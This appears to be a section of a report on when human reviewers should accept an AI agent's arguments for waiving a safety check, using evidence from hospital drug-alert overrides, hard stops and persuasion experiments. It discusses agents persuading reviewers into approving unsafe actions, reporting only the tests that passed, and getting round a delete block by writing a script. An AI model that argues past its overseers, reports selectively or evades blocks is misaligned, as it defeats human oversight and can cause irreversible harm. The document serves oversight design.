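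The most detailed evidence on how doctors weigh an AI's reasons comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with the sources it cited. The doctors also judged whether each source supported the answer. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after doctors saw the model's answers, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

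The most relevant cases for a safety check are the 48 in which the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of them (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Most doctors, then, resisted wrong answers that seemed to have no evidence behind them but accepted those that seemed to have some. This looks more like persuasion than blind deference. But the numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random. Doctors who were already beginning to doubt their own answer may have been more willing to see support in a source. The wrong answers that came with convincing sources may also have been more plausible.

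Adding an explanation doesn't reliably protect doctors from a wrong recommendation. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that language models improved less experienced doctors' diagnoses of rare blood diseases, but biased answers greatly reduced the benefit, and showing more of the model's reasoning did not restore it. An explanation from the same system that made the mistake may just make the mistake look better supported.

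### How far a reviewer has to move

None of these experiments had an AI argue against a safety check to a trained reviewer. The doctors were choosing a diagnosis, without any warning that the model's answer might be dangerous. A triggered check gives a reviewer a reason to refuse, which should make persuasion harder. But persuasion could also be easier, because a reviewer who refuses may have to find another way to finish the task, whereas the doctors had nothing to gain by accepting the model's answer.

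How persuasive an agent must be depends on how suspicious the reviewer is and how much risk they will accept. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a command will do serious damage. If they will approve it at a 10% risk (1 to 9), the agent has to lower the reviewer's estimate of the odds by a factor of 2.25. If they will accept only a 2% risk (1 to 49), the agent has to lower it by a factor of about 12.

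An AI may be able to produce even the larger shift. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, participants were on average 95% sure of a correct answer, or odds of 19 to 1, and 44% of those who talked to the model without feedback switched sides. If we take the confidence ratings literally, the odds for those who switched moved by a factor of more than 19 in a short conversation. The ratings aren't that reliable, since many of the confident answers were wrong, but few of these participants would have described themselves as undecided.

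The effect on bad waivers also depends on how many dangerous requests the reviewer would have refused without any argument:

bad waiver rate = a + (1 − a) × s

The share of dangerous requests that get approved depends on how many the reviewer would approve anyway and how many of the remaining refusals the agent's arguments reverse. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands with nobody arguing for them. If arguments reversed 44% of their refusals, the approval rate would rise to 92%. If arguments reversed the same share of refusals by a careful reviewer who would otherwise approve only 10%, that reviewer's rate would rise to about 50%.

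The 44% comes from students answering trivia questions, so neither result is a forecast. But for any value of s, persuasion adds most to the error rate of reviewers who were refusing most of the dangerous requests. If an organisation got its reviewers to stop approving requests without reading them, a persuasive agent would therefore add more to their error rate than it would have before.

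## When is it right to accept an AI's case for a waiver?

An AI agent that argues for a waiver is sometimes right, so a reviewer who always refuses will block useful work. Clinicians face the same problem with alerts, and many of their reasons for overriding them are sound.

### Reasons a reviewer can test

Most of these reasons fall into five groups. The AI versions in the table are inferred from the hospital reasons, because the hospital studies did not involve AI agents asking for permission.

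| Clinician's reason | An AI agent's version | What the reviewer can check without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The alert has the facts wrong | "These branches exist only on your machine" | The list of branches on the server |
| The patient has tolerated this before | "This script has run 40 times without a problem" | The logs, and whether the script and its target have changed |
| I will monitor the patient or adjust the dose | "I'll make a backup first" | Whether a backup exists and can restore the files |
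| There is no better option, or the benefit outweighs the risk | "The site is down and only this will fix it" | Whether the site is down, and what a colleague would try |
| Someone senior approved it | "Your manager signed this off" | The manager's own answer |

Medical alerts often have the facts wrong. Kusterbeck (2023), in *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?*, quotes Dean Sittig, an informatics professor in Houston, who says that most alerts ignore how the patient takes a drug. An ointment can set off an interaction warning that makes sense only for a pill. Software may also recommend a pregnancy test for a patient who has had a hysterectomy. A doctor can look up facts like these and settle whether the alert applies. An AI agent's correction is just as good if the reviewer can confirm it, but a true fact may not show that the check is unnecessary. For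 example, a folder named "temp" may still hold a colleague's only copy of a dataset.

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a hospital where past tolerance was the reason for 26% of overrides. Past tolerance is weaker evidence when the harm is rare or severe. Poly and colleagues report that physicians overrode about two-thirds of the allergy alerts that listed anaphylaxis, a life-threatening reaction, sometimes because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Some of those overrides were probably right, since allergy records are often wrong, but about 35% of patients who have had anaphylaxis have it again.

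An agent's clean record can also be weaker evidence than it seems. A script that does damage in 7% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 40 runs without a problem. Ruling out a 2% failure rate with about 95% confidence takes about 150 clean runs, and the script and its target have to stay the same for all of them.

A safeguard is a much more convincing reason for a waiver when it is already in place than when it is only promised. Van De Sijpe and colleagues found that prescribers at Leuven overrode alerts about drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm when they had already arranged a follow-up heart tracing. The Boston prescribers, by contrast, kept only about a third of their promises to monitor. If an AI agent promises to make a backup, the reviewer can refuse the action, let the agent make the backup, and then approve the action. This doesn't help if the safeguard can't undo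 the harm. For example, a backup can't make a published password secret again.

A claim that the benefit outweighs the risk is harder to test. Kusterbeck's article gives the example of a patient at the end of life, for whom a standard recommendation may no longer be appropriate. The right choice depends partly on what the patient wants. Likewise, an agent can estimate a risk but can't decide how much risk its user should accept. A claim that there is no alternative is easier to test, and capable systems do get such claims wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in physics. Without web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two as impossible, but it solved both when it could search the literature.

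Approval by someone senior often means very little. "Physician approved override" was the most common reason in the two Saudi hospitals, but the person choosing it was normally the physician placing the order. Clinicians chose another option on the menu in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, "Consulted Physician, OK Received", for only 0.3% of overrides, and that option does describe a second person's decision. In 6 of the 18 typed explanations that Slight and colleagues found in Boston, clinicians wrote that another provider had recommended the drug. That provider may never have learned of the alert because, as Wright and colleagues point out, other users often can't see override reasons. When an agent cites a senior person's approval, the reviewer needs to know whether that person approved this particular action and knew about the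 warning. For example, a manager who asked for a tidy server has not necessarily agreed to delete anything.

In Kusterbeck's article, the Boston researcher David Bates advises doctors to document why a recommendation does not suit a particular patient. Sittig adds that if the doctor turns out to be wrong, the record makes the mistake look more like an error of judgement than carelessness. But recording a reason doesn't make it true, so for an AI agent's action, a note of which fact the reviewer confirmed would be more useful than a copy of the agent's explanation.

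### Why a convincing argument can be weak evidence

Often the reviewer can't look up the answer and has only the agent's argument. How far it should reassure them depends on how often the agent could argue equally well for an unsafe action:

posterior odds of danger = prior odds × (chance of so good an argument if the action is unsafe ÷ chance if it is safe)

The prior odds are the odds of danger before the reviewer reads the argument. They should already reflect that a check fired, so the check's positive predictive value is a good starting estimate.

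Suppose 20 of every 100 flagged requests are unsafe, and the agent argues convincingly for 30% of the unsafe requests and 90% of the safe ones. It then makes 6 convincing arguments for unsafe requests and 72 for safe ones, so a request with a convincing argument has a 6 in 78 chance, or about 8%, of being unsafe.

A more capable agent might argue convincingly for 85% of unsafe requests. It would make 17 convincing arguments for unsafe actions and the same 72 for safe ones, so the risk would be 17 in 89, or about 19%. The reviewer would learn almost nothing from such an argument, even though it may sound as good as the weaker agent's.

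These figures are invented, but the persuasion experiments suggest that the example of the more capable agent is closer to reality. Jones and colleagues measured success rates for models of 71% when arguing for falsehoods and 81% when arguing for truths. At those rates, a reviewer who began with a 20% risk estimate and found the model persuasive should lower it only to about 18%. Human advisers had success rates of 33% for falsehoods and 65% for truths, which would lower the estimate to about 11%. Being persuaded by an ordinary person was therefore better evidence than being persuaded by a model.

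The comparison is rough because the researchers told the models which side to argue. A real agent may withdraw a request when it recognises the danger, and if it did so reliably, its arguments would deserve more weight. But an agent that has overlooked the danger will argue for the action sincerely.

An unconvincing argument can be more informative. It would raise the estimated risk from 20% to 64% with the less capable agent, because that agent rarely argues badly for a safe request. With the more capable agent, it would raise the estimate only to 27%.

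Reviewers can also go wrong by counting arguments as if they were independent. Three convincing arguments would cut the risk that an action is unsafe from 20% to below 1% if they were independent and each was three times as likely to be found for a safe action as for an unsafe one. But three arguments from the same agent are not independent, because an agent that can write one good argument for an unsafe action can probably write two more.

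### How low the risk has to be

Whether an 8% risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. If a refusal costs the same delay whether or not the action is safe, the reviewer should waive the check only when:

chance of danger × cost of harm < cost of delay

If the harm would be 50 times as bad as the delay, the reviewer should approve a waiver only when the chance of danger is below 1 in 50, or 2%. An 8% risk is about four times that limit, even though the agent's argument more than halved the original risk. If the harm would be only ten times as bad, the limit is 10%, so the reviewer should approve at 8% but refuse at 19%. The right decision therefore depends on how well the agent can argue for unsafe actions.

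Under the same rule, refusing can be a mistake. If only 1% of flagged requests are unsafe and each unsafe action is still as bad as 50 delays, refusing 1,000 requests causes 1,000 delays. Approving them all lets through 10 unsafe actions, which together are as bad as 500 delays. The reviewer would do better to approve everything, even if the agent gave no reasons.

Both losses are hard to estimate, and the reviewer may not bear them equally. A developer who refuses a request loses an afternoon, but a customer may suffer most of the harm from a bad approval, so a developer who considers only their own losses will approve too much. Averages are also a better guide to small, frequent losses than to ruinous ones. A company that couldn't survive losing its database should accept much less risk than the average suggests.

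### The case for trusting a more accurate system

The calculations so far treat the reviewer's own estimate of the risk as correct. This is becoming harder to justify because capable AI systems are often right about things that people get wrong.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

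A doctor who overruled such a system whenever they disagreed would usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. If their errors were independent, the system would be right in about 90% of the complex cases where only one of them was right. If they tend to get the same hard cases wrong, that share would be even higher.

The physicians worked alone, without specialist teams, and simulated cases can't show whether patients would do better. However, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model also matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included the cases of past patients from a Boston emergency department.

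Reviewers can also reject an AI's correct work because their own solution is wrong. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, and no other model solved the remaining one. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and after the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case.

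Writing about clinical decision aids in 2023, Sittig argued that computer recommendations can be "totally wrong", whereas people are often close to the right answer even when they make a mistake. This contrast fits current AI models less well. For example, in one of its few errors on the physics problems, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data the problem specified, a mistake a competent physicist could also make.

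Refusing a correct AI can therefore harm people as well as waste time. Refusing every request would work like a hard stop, and one near-hard stop in a hospital delayed important treatment. In Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, a doctor who rejects the AI's suspicion may miss a cancer, although accepting it may put the patient through unnecessary and harmful care.

### What accuracy does not settle

An AI's high average accuracy is a reason to take its case seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a particular flagged request is to be safe, because a check may select the cases in which the AI's judgement is worst. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that a model was right on only 46 of 122 low-confidence questions (38%), the ones where human judgement was most needed. Showing people the model's answers helped a great deal when it was right, but when it was wrong,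 they adopted its answer more than half the time.

A diagnosis or a calculation also has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, but whether an agent should delete a branch depends on what the owner wants, which the agent may have misunderstood. GPT-6 Astra didn't need anyone's permission to finish a physics problem, while an agent at a permission prompt can't finish its task until the reviewer agrees.

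Total harm can rise even as accuracy improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by 50%. The paper also notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors, so an AI's remaining mistakes may become harder to catch as it improves. This weakens the case for relying on human review as much as the case for trusting the AI.

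### Evidence the reviewer can check separately

One way to use a superior system without taking its word is to make waivers depend on evidence the reviewer can check separately. In the physics problems, the experts accepted Astra's disputed answers because they went back to their own solutions and found the errors, so its persuasiveness didn't matter. Chandra and colleagues had also chosen problems with hard-to-guess answers, mostly specific numbers, so faulty reasoning would rarely produce a correct one.

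A reviewer can likewise look for a result that an unsafe action would rarely produce. Suppose that 95% of safe requests and 5% of unsafe ones pass a test. If 20 of every 100 requests are unsafe, 76 safe requests and 1 unsafe one will pass, so a request that passes has a 1 in 77 chance of being unsafe, or about 1.3%. That is below the 2% limit, whereas a convincing argument from either agent would leave the risk above it. For the old branches, the reviewer could list any work that exists only there. If the list is empty, deleting the branches loses no work.

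*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, says that, in general, a discovery deserves trust in proportion to the strength of the independent check on it. But the survey warns that a human reviewer may adopt the agent's framing of the problem. The review would then show that the reviewer agrees with the agent, but not that the agent's claim is true.

Reading the agent's own record of its work is a poor substitute for a separate check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they reviewed a long display of the agent's steps and summaries.

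Even true evidence can mislead if the agent chooses it. If three tests pass and one fails, the agent can report only the three, and a reviewer who confirms them will feel well informed. A sensible precaution is for reviewers to decide, before reading the agent's case, what would have to be true for the action to be safe, and then check whether it is. Busy reviewers may not do this consistently.

A more serious objection is that checking takes too long. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that verification must take less effort than uncritical acceptance, and describes a reviewer who skims a code change because working out what it should do and running the tests would take far longer than clicking "approve". If every waiver requires evidence that takes an hour to check, many reviewers will probably approve without checking.

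A capable agent can reduce the work of checking its case, since confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. A doctor might never think of a rare disease but could still order the blood test that would confirm it or rule it out. So a reviewer can benefit from an AI that knows more than they do, as long as its claim predicts something they can observe.

### When the reviewer can't check anything

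Sometimes the reviewer can't follow the analysis behind the agent's case and has no simple way to test it. Asking another AI to check the analysis may help, but *Flow-by-Flow* points out that someone then has to verify the second AI's verdict too.

Approving a waiver can be right even when the agent could argue almost as well for an unsafe action. Its argument should then barely change the reviewer's estimate of the risk, so the reviewer should weigh the prior risk of harm against the delay. If an unsafe action would be 50 times as bad as a delay, the reviewer should refuse if 20% of such requests are unsafe and approve if 1% are.

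The agent's record can improve the estimate of the prior risk if experts have graded its earlier requests. As with the script, if none of about 150 similar requests was unsafe, a risk above 2% would be unlikely. The requests have to be similar because a reviewer can learn little about deletions from a long record of harmless test runs, and even less from a high score in physics or medicine.

Another option is to change the action so that a mistake does less harm. The agent could archive the old branches for a month instead of deleting them. If a mistake were then as bad as 4 delays instead of 50, the acceptable risk would rise from 2% to 25%, and the reviewer could approve even at a 19% risk.

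Waivers are harder to judge in an emergency. When a hospital's records system is down, an hour's delay may do nearly as much harm as a mistake, so a fairly high risk may be worth taking. But an agent can argue that a situation is urgent as fluently as that an action is safe. Before accepting a higher risk because of urgency, the reviewer should confirm the outage with someone who uses the system, which may take only a phone call.

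## Does making a check harder to waive prevent bad waivers?

An organisation can try to prevent careless waivers by making every waiver take more effort. The reviewer may have to click a button, give a reason, obtain a password or call a colleague, or the software may not allow a waiver at all. A bigger obstacle should stop more flagged actions, but it may stop good ones too. Most hospital studies measured only how many orders were stopped, not whether they should have been.

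### Clicks and required reasons

Requiring a click is supposed to interrupt people long enough for them to read the warning, but the value of the interruption is uncertain. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that alerts requiring a response improved prescribing in 8 of 12 randomised trials. All four studies of passive alerts, which require no response, also reported improvements, but none was randomised.

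Requiring a reason should do more, because a prescriber who can't think of a justification may drop the order. But prescribers can pick a ready-made justification from a menu, or type nonsense into a text box, as clinicians in two Saudi hospitals did when they entered random letters.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested this kind of obstacle on orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which also raise the risk of bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to see either a passive commercial alert (the control) or a customised alert that required an active response. According to the trial's registry record, Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*, prescribers who saw the customised alert had to pause and enter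 a reason for overriding it.

The researchers wanted clinicians not to reorder the drug that had set off the alert. Clinicians did not reorder it after 114 of 464 customised alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%), so the alert that was harder to waive did slightly worse. The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.16). Given the control group's 28%, that interval corresponds to a true rate of not reordering of roughly 15 to 35% after customised alerts. Requiring an active response could therefore have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

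One possible explanation is that the passive alert had already persuaded everyone who was willing to change an order. In that case, the extra step only collected reasons from people who had made up their minds.

### A password from the pharmacist

Doctors at Leuven override the most serious alerts with a password, an extra step they can complete alone. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan in which a doctor who wanted to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs had to contact the hospital pharmacist for a password that changed every day. The doctor also had to pick a reason on the screen.

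In a year, the system produced 1,449 alerts, but many came from the same doctor ordering the same drugs for the same patient. Some doctors had pressed "cancel" thinking it would override the alert, found that they had cancelled the order, and started again. Nasuhara and colleagues merged the repeats, leaving 170 alerts. Doctors cancelled 59 of these orders (34.7%) and obtained a password for the other 111 (65.3%). Counting every press of "cancel" as compliance would have made the password look much more effective than it was.

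Alert fatigue is a poor explanation for these overrides. The hospital had about 550 doctors, so even counting repeats, the average doctor saw fewer than three of these alerts a year. Those who overrode an alert also had to contact the pharmacist first, so they did not click through by reflex but chose the drugs knowing about the warning.

The prescribers may have been right. The medical records showed no incidents from the overridden combinations up to 28 months after the prescriptions. But zero incidents in 111 cases is compatible with a true incident rate of nearly 3%, and records can miss harm. The study also had no control group, so it can't show how many orders would have gone through with an ordinary click.

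The recorded reasons don't help, because nearly all were "others". The system logged each password but not what the doctor and pharmacist discussed, so some calls may have been careful consultations and others just requests for the day's password.

The figures for particular drugs suggest that the obstacle stopped some low-risk orders as well as dangerous ones. Doctors overrode 35 of 43 alerts about statins with fibrates, two kinds of medicine for blood fats, but only 7 of 17 about a diarrhoea medicine with an iron supplement, which Nasuhara and colleagues class as a low-risk pair. Perhaps the diarrhoea medicine was easier to do without. Doctors also cancelled four orders for a high-risk pair, the antifungal voriconazole with the sedative triazolam, so the alerts probably prevented some dangerous prescriptions too.

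### The near-hard stop in Philadelphia

The best evidence on checks that are harder to waive comes from a second trial by the same Philadelphia group. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) tested an alert for orders combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the pair in this report's first example. The software blocked the order unless the clinician called the pharmacist or stated that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems.

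The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to either the near-hard stop or the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist called the prescriber about the interaction. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 437 alerts fired and that the researchers analysed 342 of them as separate events. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

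| | Near-hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within 10 minutes | 83 | 128 |

The obstacle cut the odds of reordering to about 0.12 times those in the control group. The ten-minute limit may have exaggerated the gap, since it left out cases where a pharmacist called half an hour later and changed the prescriber's mind. Still, an effect this large is hard to dismiss, whereas requiring a reason failed in the same hospital group.

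The researchers stopped the trial after six months because treatment had been delayed for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Strom thought the prescribers had probably become distracted partway through and never called the pharmacist. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four patients was harmed.

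The danger was real, though. In an editorial accompanying the trial, David Bates pointed out that this antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections. Patients who needed it urgently faced a greater risk from the delay than from the interaction. The exemption on the screen covered only patients taking the antibiotic to prevent one kind of pneumonia, so a doctor treating an active infection apparently had to make the phone call. The patients who missed their warfarin had less protection against clots because of an alert meant to prevent bleeding.

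The hospital found these delays partly by luck. Its ethics board at first objected to the trial because it thought the near-hard stop was so obviously better that the control group might suffer without it. The board allowed the trial on condition that someone monitored the patients for harm, and that monitoring found the delays in the group with the near-hard stop. If the hospital had installed the near-hard stop without a trial and tracked only how often doctors complied, it would have looked like a great success.

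### Why compliance can hide the damage

Under the ten-minute rule, a response counts as desired whether a resident drops a dangerous order or forgets to call about a necessary one, so the trial's 111 successes probably include the four delays.

Suppose a hospital flags 100 orders, half of which should not go ahead, and doctors abandon 57 of them. That compliance rate fits very different results:

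| | Bad orders stopped | Good orders stopped | Bad orders that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 50 | 7 | 0 |
| Worst case | 7 | 50 | 43 |

Telling these cases apart requires grading the abandoned orders as well as the overrides. In the override research described earlier, researchers mostly graded only the overrides. When compliance is higher than the share of valid alerts, some of the abandoned orders must have been good. If only 20 of the 100 orders were bad, abandoning 57 would mean losing at least 37 good ones.

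Making a check harder to waive mostly stops people who don't care enough to make the extra effort. This helps when they were about to approve something out of habit. But a confident person will make the effort, so it does little to prevent confident mistakes like those of the medical residents in Rotterdam who believed that two blood-pressure drugs were a standard combination. It may also lead a busy doctor with a good reason to waive the check to give up or forget.

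A medium-strength obstacle is of little use if it stops the same share of safe and unsafe actions. In the earlier example, where an unsafe action does as much harm as 50 delays, it is best to stop every flagged action if 20% of them are unsafe, and none if only 1% are. A medium-strength obstacle is worth having only if it stops a larger share of unsafe actions than of safe ones, or if nobody knows whether unsafe actions are common enough to justify stopping everything.

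### Approval from someone who can refuse

A third party can make an obstacle more selective by judging each request. Several hospitals have tried this with tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that can cause severe diarrhoea but many people carry harmlessly. If a doctor tests a patient whose diarrhoea comes from laxatives, a positive result may lead the doctor to prescribe antibiotics the patient doesn't need.

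*Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes a North Carolina hospital where an ordinary alert had no effect. In 2022 the hospital began blocking tests that broke its guidelines unless a specialist in antibiotic use approved an exception. Over the study period, doctors ordered 85 such tests. The specialists reviewed 53 of the orders, approving 33 and refusing 20. None of the patients whose tests they refused later received antibiotics for the infection, and the one who needed a test later in the same stay tested negative. Those refusals seem to have been right, but no one can say whether it was right to abandon the 111 orders in Philadelphia.

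But for the other 32 orders (38%), doctors went to someone else for approval or did not seek it. A senior doctor emailed 18 of them to ask why, and three had not known about the rule. Doctors bypassed the rule for 53% of the guideline-breaking tests in the first month and still did so for 33% in the sixth.

In five Michigan hospitals, doctors could get past the block on *C. difficile* test orders only if the medical director of infection prevention or a deputy agreed. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues, 2023) reports that test orders per patient-day fell by 28%. The director or a deputy lifted the block 289 times, which led to 248 tests, 26 of them positive. An absolute block would have delayed or prevented those 26 diagnoses. Shallal and colleagues found no patient readmitted with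 the infection because of a delayed test. They didn't know how many times the block had appeared, so they couldn't calculate how often doctors gave up.

Requiring doctors to phone for approval adds a second judgement only if the person who answers is willing to refuse. Shallal and colleagues cite an earlier scheme in which doctors needed a passcode from the microbiology laboratory, and the laboratory approved every request. Having to call could still put off a doctor who didn't care much about the test.

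### Absolute blocks

An absolute block leaves the person at the screen with no decision to make. It works best where almost no exception could be justified. Strom's example in *International Business Times* was prescribing the acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 652-bed hospital that tried both kinds of alert for *C. difficile* tests on patients taking laxatives. It began with a soft stop, an alert that staff could ignore. For six months, a physician also contacted everyone who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test. The hospital's standardised infection ratio, which compares its recorded infections with the number expected, did not improve. The hospital then switched to a hard stop, which blocked the tests completely, and the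 ratio fell significantly.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Other things may have changed between the two periods, and American hospitals report these infections from positive tests, so a hospital that blocks tests will record fewer infections even if just as many patients are ill. The same problem affects the 58% fall in infections that Shallal and colleagues report. Testing less can help when many positives are false alarms, but we can't tell from the infection rate how many false alarms were avoided and how many true cases were missed.

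### Workarounds

In 2018, Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, four of the studies compared hard stops with soft ones, and the hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, on orders to renew physical restraints, both kinds of alert did better than no alert, with no difference between them. None of the studies compared how often patients were harmed under the two designs. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* found a similar gap in research on prescribing alerts generally. Some studies measured benefits and others measured harms, so the net benefit is hard to estimate.

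Ten of the studies in the 2018 review reported users' opinions, and in three of those, users accepted the hard stops poorly. In one, doctors had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. Documentation didn't increase, and doctors reported avoiding the template. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In the third, a compulsory pain assessment led many providers to take the fastest route through the form, even when this produced a contradictory record.

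False data is worse than an honest override, which leaves a record that someone went ahead despite a warning. False data makes it look as though the warning never applied, and it can mislead the next person who opens the chart.

Nurses face a similar obstacle when they must scan a barcode before giving a drug. ECRI's *Implement strategies to prevent persistent medication errors and hazards* (2024) describes staff who scan after giving the drug, or scan the code on something else, such as an empty bag already hanging by the bed. ECRI treats these workarounds as a possible sign that the system doesn't fit the work, or that staff lack training or don't know the risks. Disciplining staff won't be enough to fix the problem if the barcode won't scan and the patient needs the drug.

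Hospitals where staff accepted hard stops had usually involved those staff in the design, revised the design several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed staff's acceptance to how rarely the hard stop appeared.

### Irreversible and routine AI actions

None of these studies involved AI agents, so their lessons for agents are inferences. The most direct inference is that asking reviewers to type a reason probably won't prevent many bad approvals. This requirement made no detectable difference to doctors who had to write their own reasons, and an agent can write a plausible reason for the reviewer to paste in. A useful obstacle would require something the agent can't supply, such as confirmation from the owner of the data.

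A hard stop makes sense for irreversible actions when waiting does little harm. If an agent wants to delete a database, a wrong refusal delays the deletion by a day, while a wrong approval may destroy the company's records. For the Philadelphia patients, however, the delay itself could have done lasting damage. The same could be true when an agent asks to disconnect a server during a cyberattack. Because blocking every irreversible action can itself cause irreversible harm, urgent cases need a person who can answer quickly and has the authority to approve the action.

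Software can also prevent the failure that Strom suspected. The resident in Philadelphia had to remember to call the pharmacist, but software could keep a blocked request on a visible list, with a deadline and a named person responsible, until someone approves or rejects it.

The agent may find workarounds too. A rule that blocks one delete command does little to protect files if the agent can write a script that deletes them, so the block should cover every way of deleting them, for instance by denying the agent permission to delete anything in that folder.

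Strong obstacles are poorly suited to routine actions. Most of these actions are harmless, so a block would mainly stop good work, and developers can avoid the obstacles far more easily than doctors can. Many already let their agents run commands without asking. Developers who had to call a colleague before every test run would probably turn the checks off, and might also lose the protection on the database. Keeping hard stops rare and separate from the ordinary approval settings would make that less likely.

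## Do fewer checks, better information or a different decision-maker work better?

Hospitals have tried three alternatives to making a check harder to waive: showing reviewers fewer checks, telling them more about each one, and giving the decision to someone else. Giving the decision to someone else looks most promising, partly because it includes the other two. A pharmacist who takes over the alerts discards most of the bad ones and looks up the missing facts.

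### Removing and ranking alerts

Nine Dutch intensive care units tested a shorter list of alerts in a trial of 9,887 patients. One after another, in random order, the units switched to software that warned only about drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. Patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations (95% interval 5 to 18%). *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* also reports that patients spent less time in intensive care and that staff properly monitored more of the risky combinations they did use. The paper treats the trial as evidence for adapting alerts to the ward.

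The 12% estimate accounts for differences between patients and for changes over time. The unadjusted fall was 26%, from 35.6 to 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drugs given. But in this kind of trial, more patients get the new system as time passes, so the unadjusted figure would also include any other improvement during the year.

Only five of the nine units in the trial already had interaction alerts, so the other four seem to have gone from no alerts to a few good ones. The result supports having a short, relevant list, but doesn't show how much of the benefit came from deleting irrelevant alerts.

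A hospital can also keep all its alerts and rank them by severity. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at a hospital that ranked them, and 34% at one that didn't. Doctors would be unlikely to accept every alert they could dismiss, so the first hospital probably blocked those orders, as the Boston practices do at Level 1. If so, the 100% acceptance was due more to the block than to the ranking.

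Results from Leuven are less encouraging. Physicians and pharmacists there sorted drug interactions by severity and kept the password step for the worst ones. Van De Sijpe and colleagues found that, over two years, prescribers still overrode 33,888 of these 38,409 alerts (88.2%).

Experts still favour ranking drug interactions by severity, according to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, but they disagree on how many levels to use. One suggested rating an interaction as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative. By the same logic, an AI agent's request to delete a folder should be rated more severe if archiving it would do just as well.

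Users may not agree on which alerts to remove either. When Van De Sijpe and colleagues surveyed doctors at Leuven, 36% of those who answered the question named the alert about combining two blood thinners as the least useful, but 31% named the same alert when asked about the most useful ones.

### How more oversight can let more harm through

The main argument for checking fewer of an AI agent's actions is that reviewers have limited attention. As an invented example, suppose an agent proposes five dangerous actions among many harmless ones. If the software sends the reviewer the 40 riskiest-looking requests, including four of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of those four, an average of 1.4 dangerous actions get through. If it sends 200 requests, including all five dangerous ones, and the tired reviewer catches only half of the five, an average of 2.5 get through. Sending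 200 would be safer only if the reviewer caught more than 72% of the dangerous requests.

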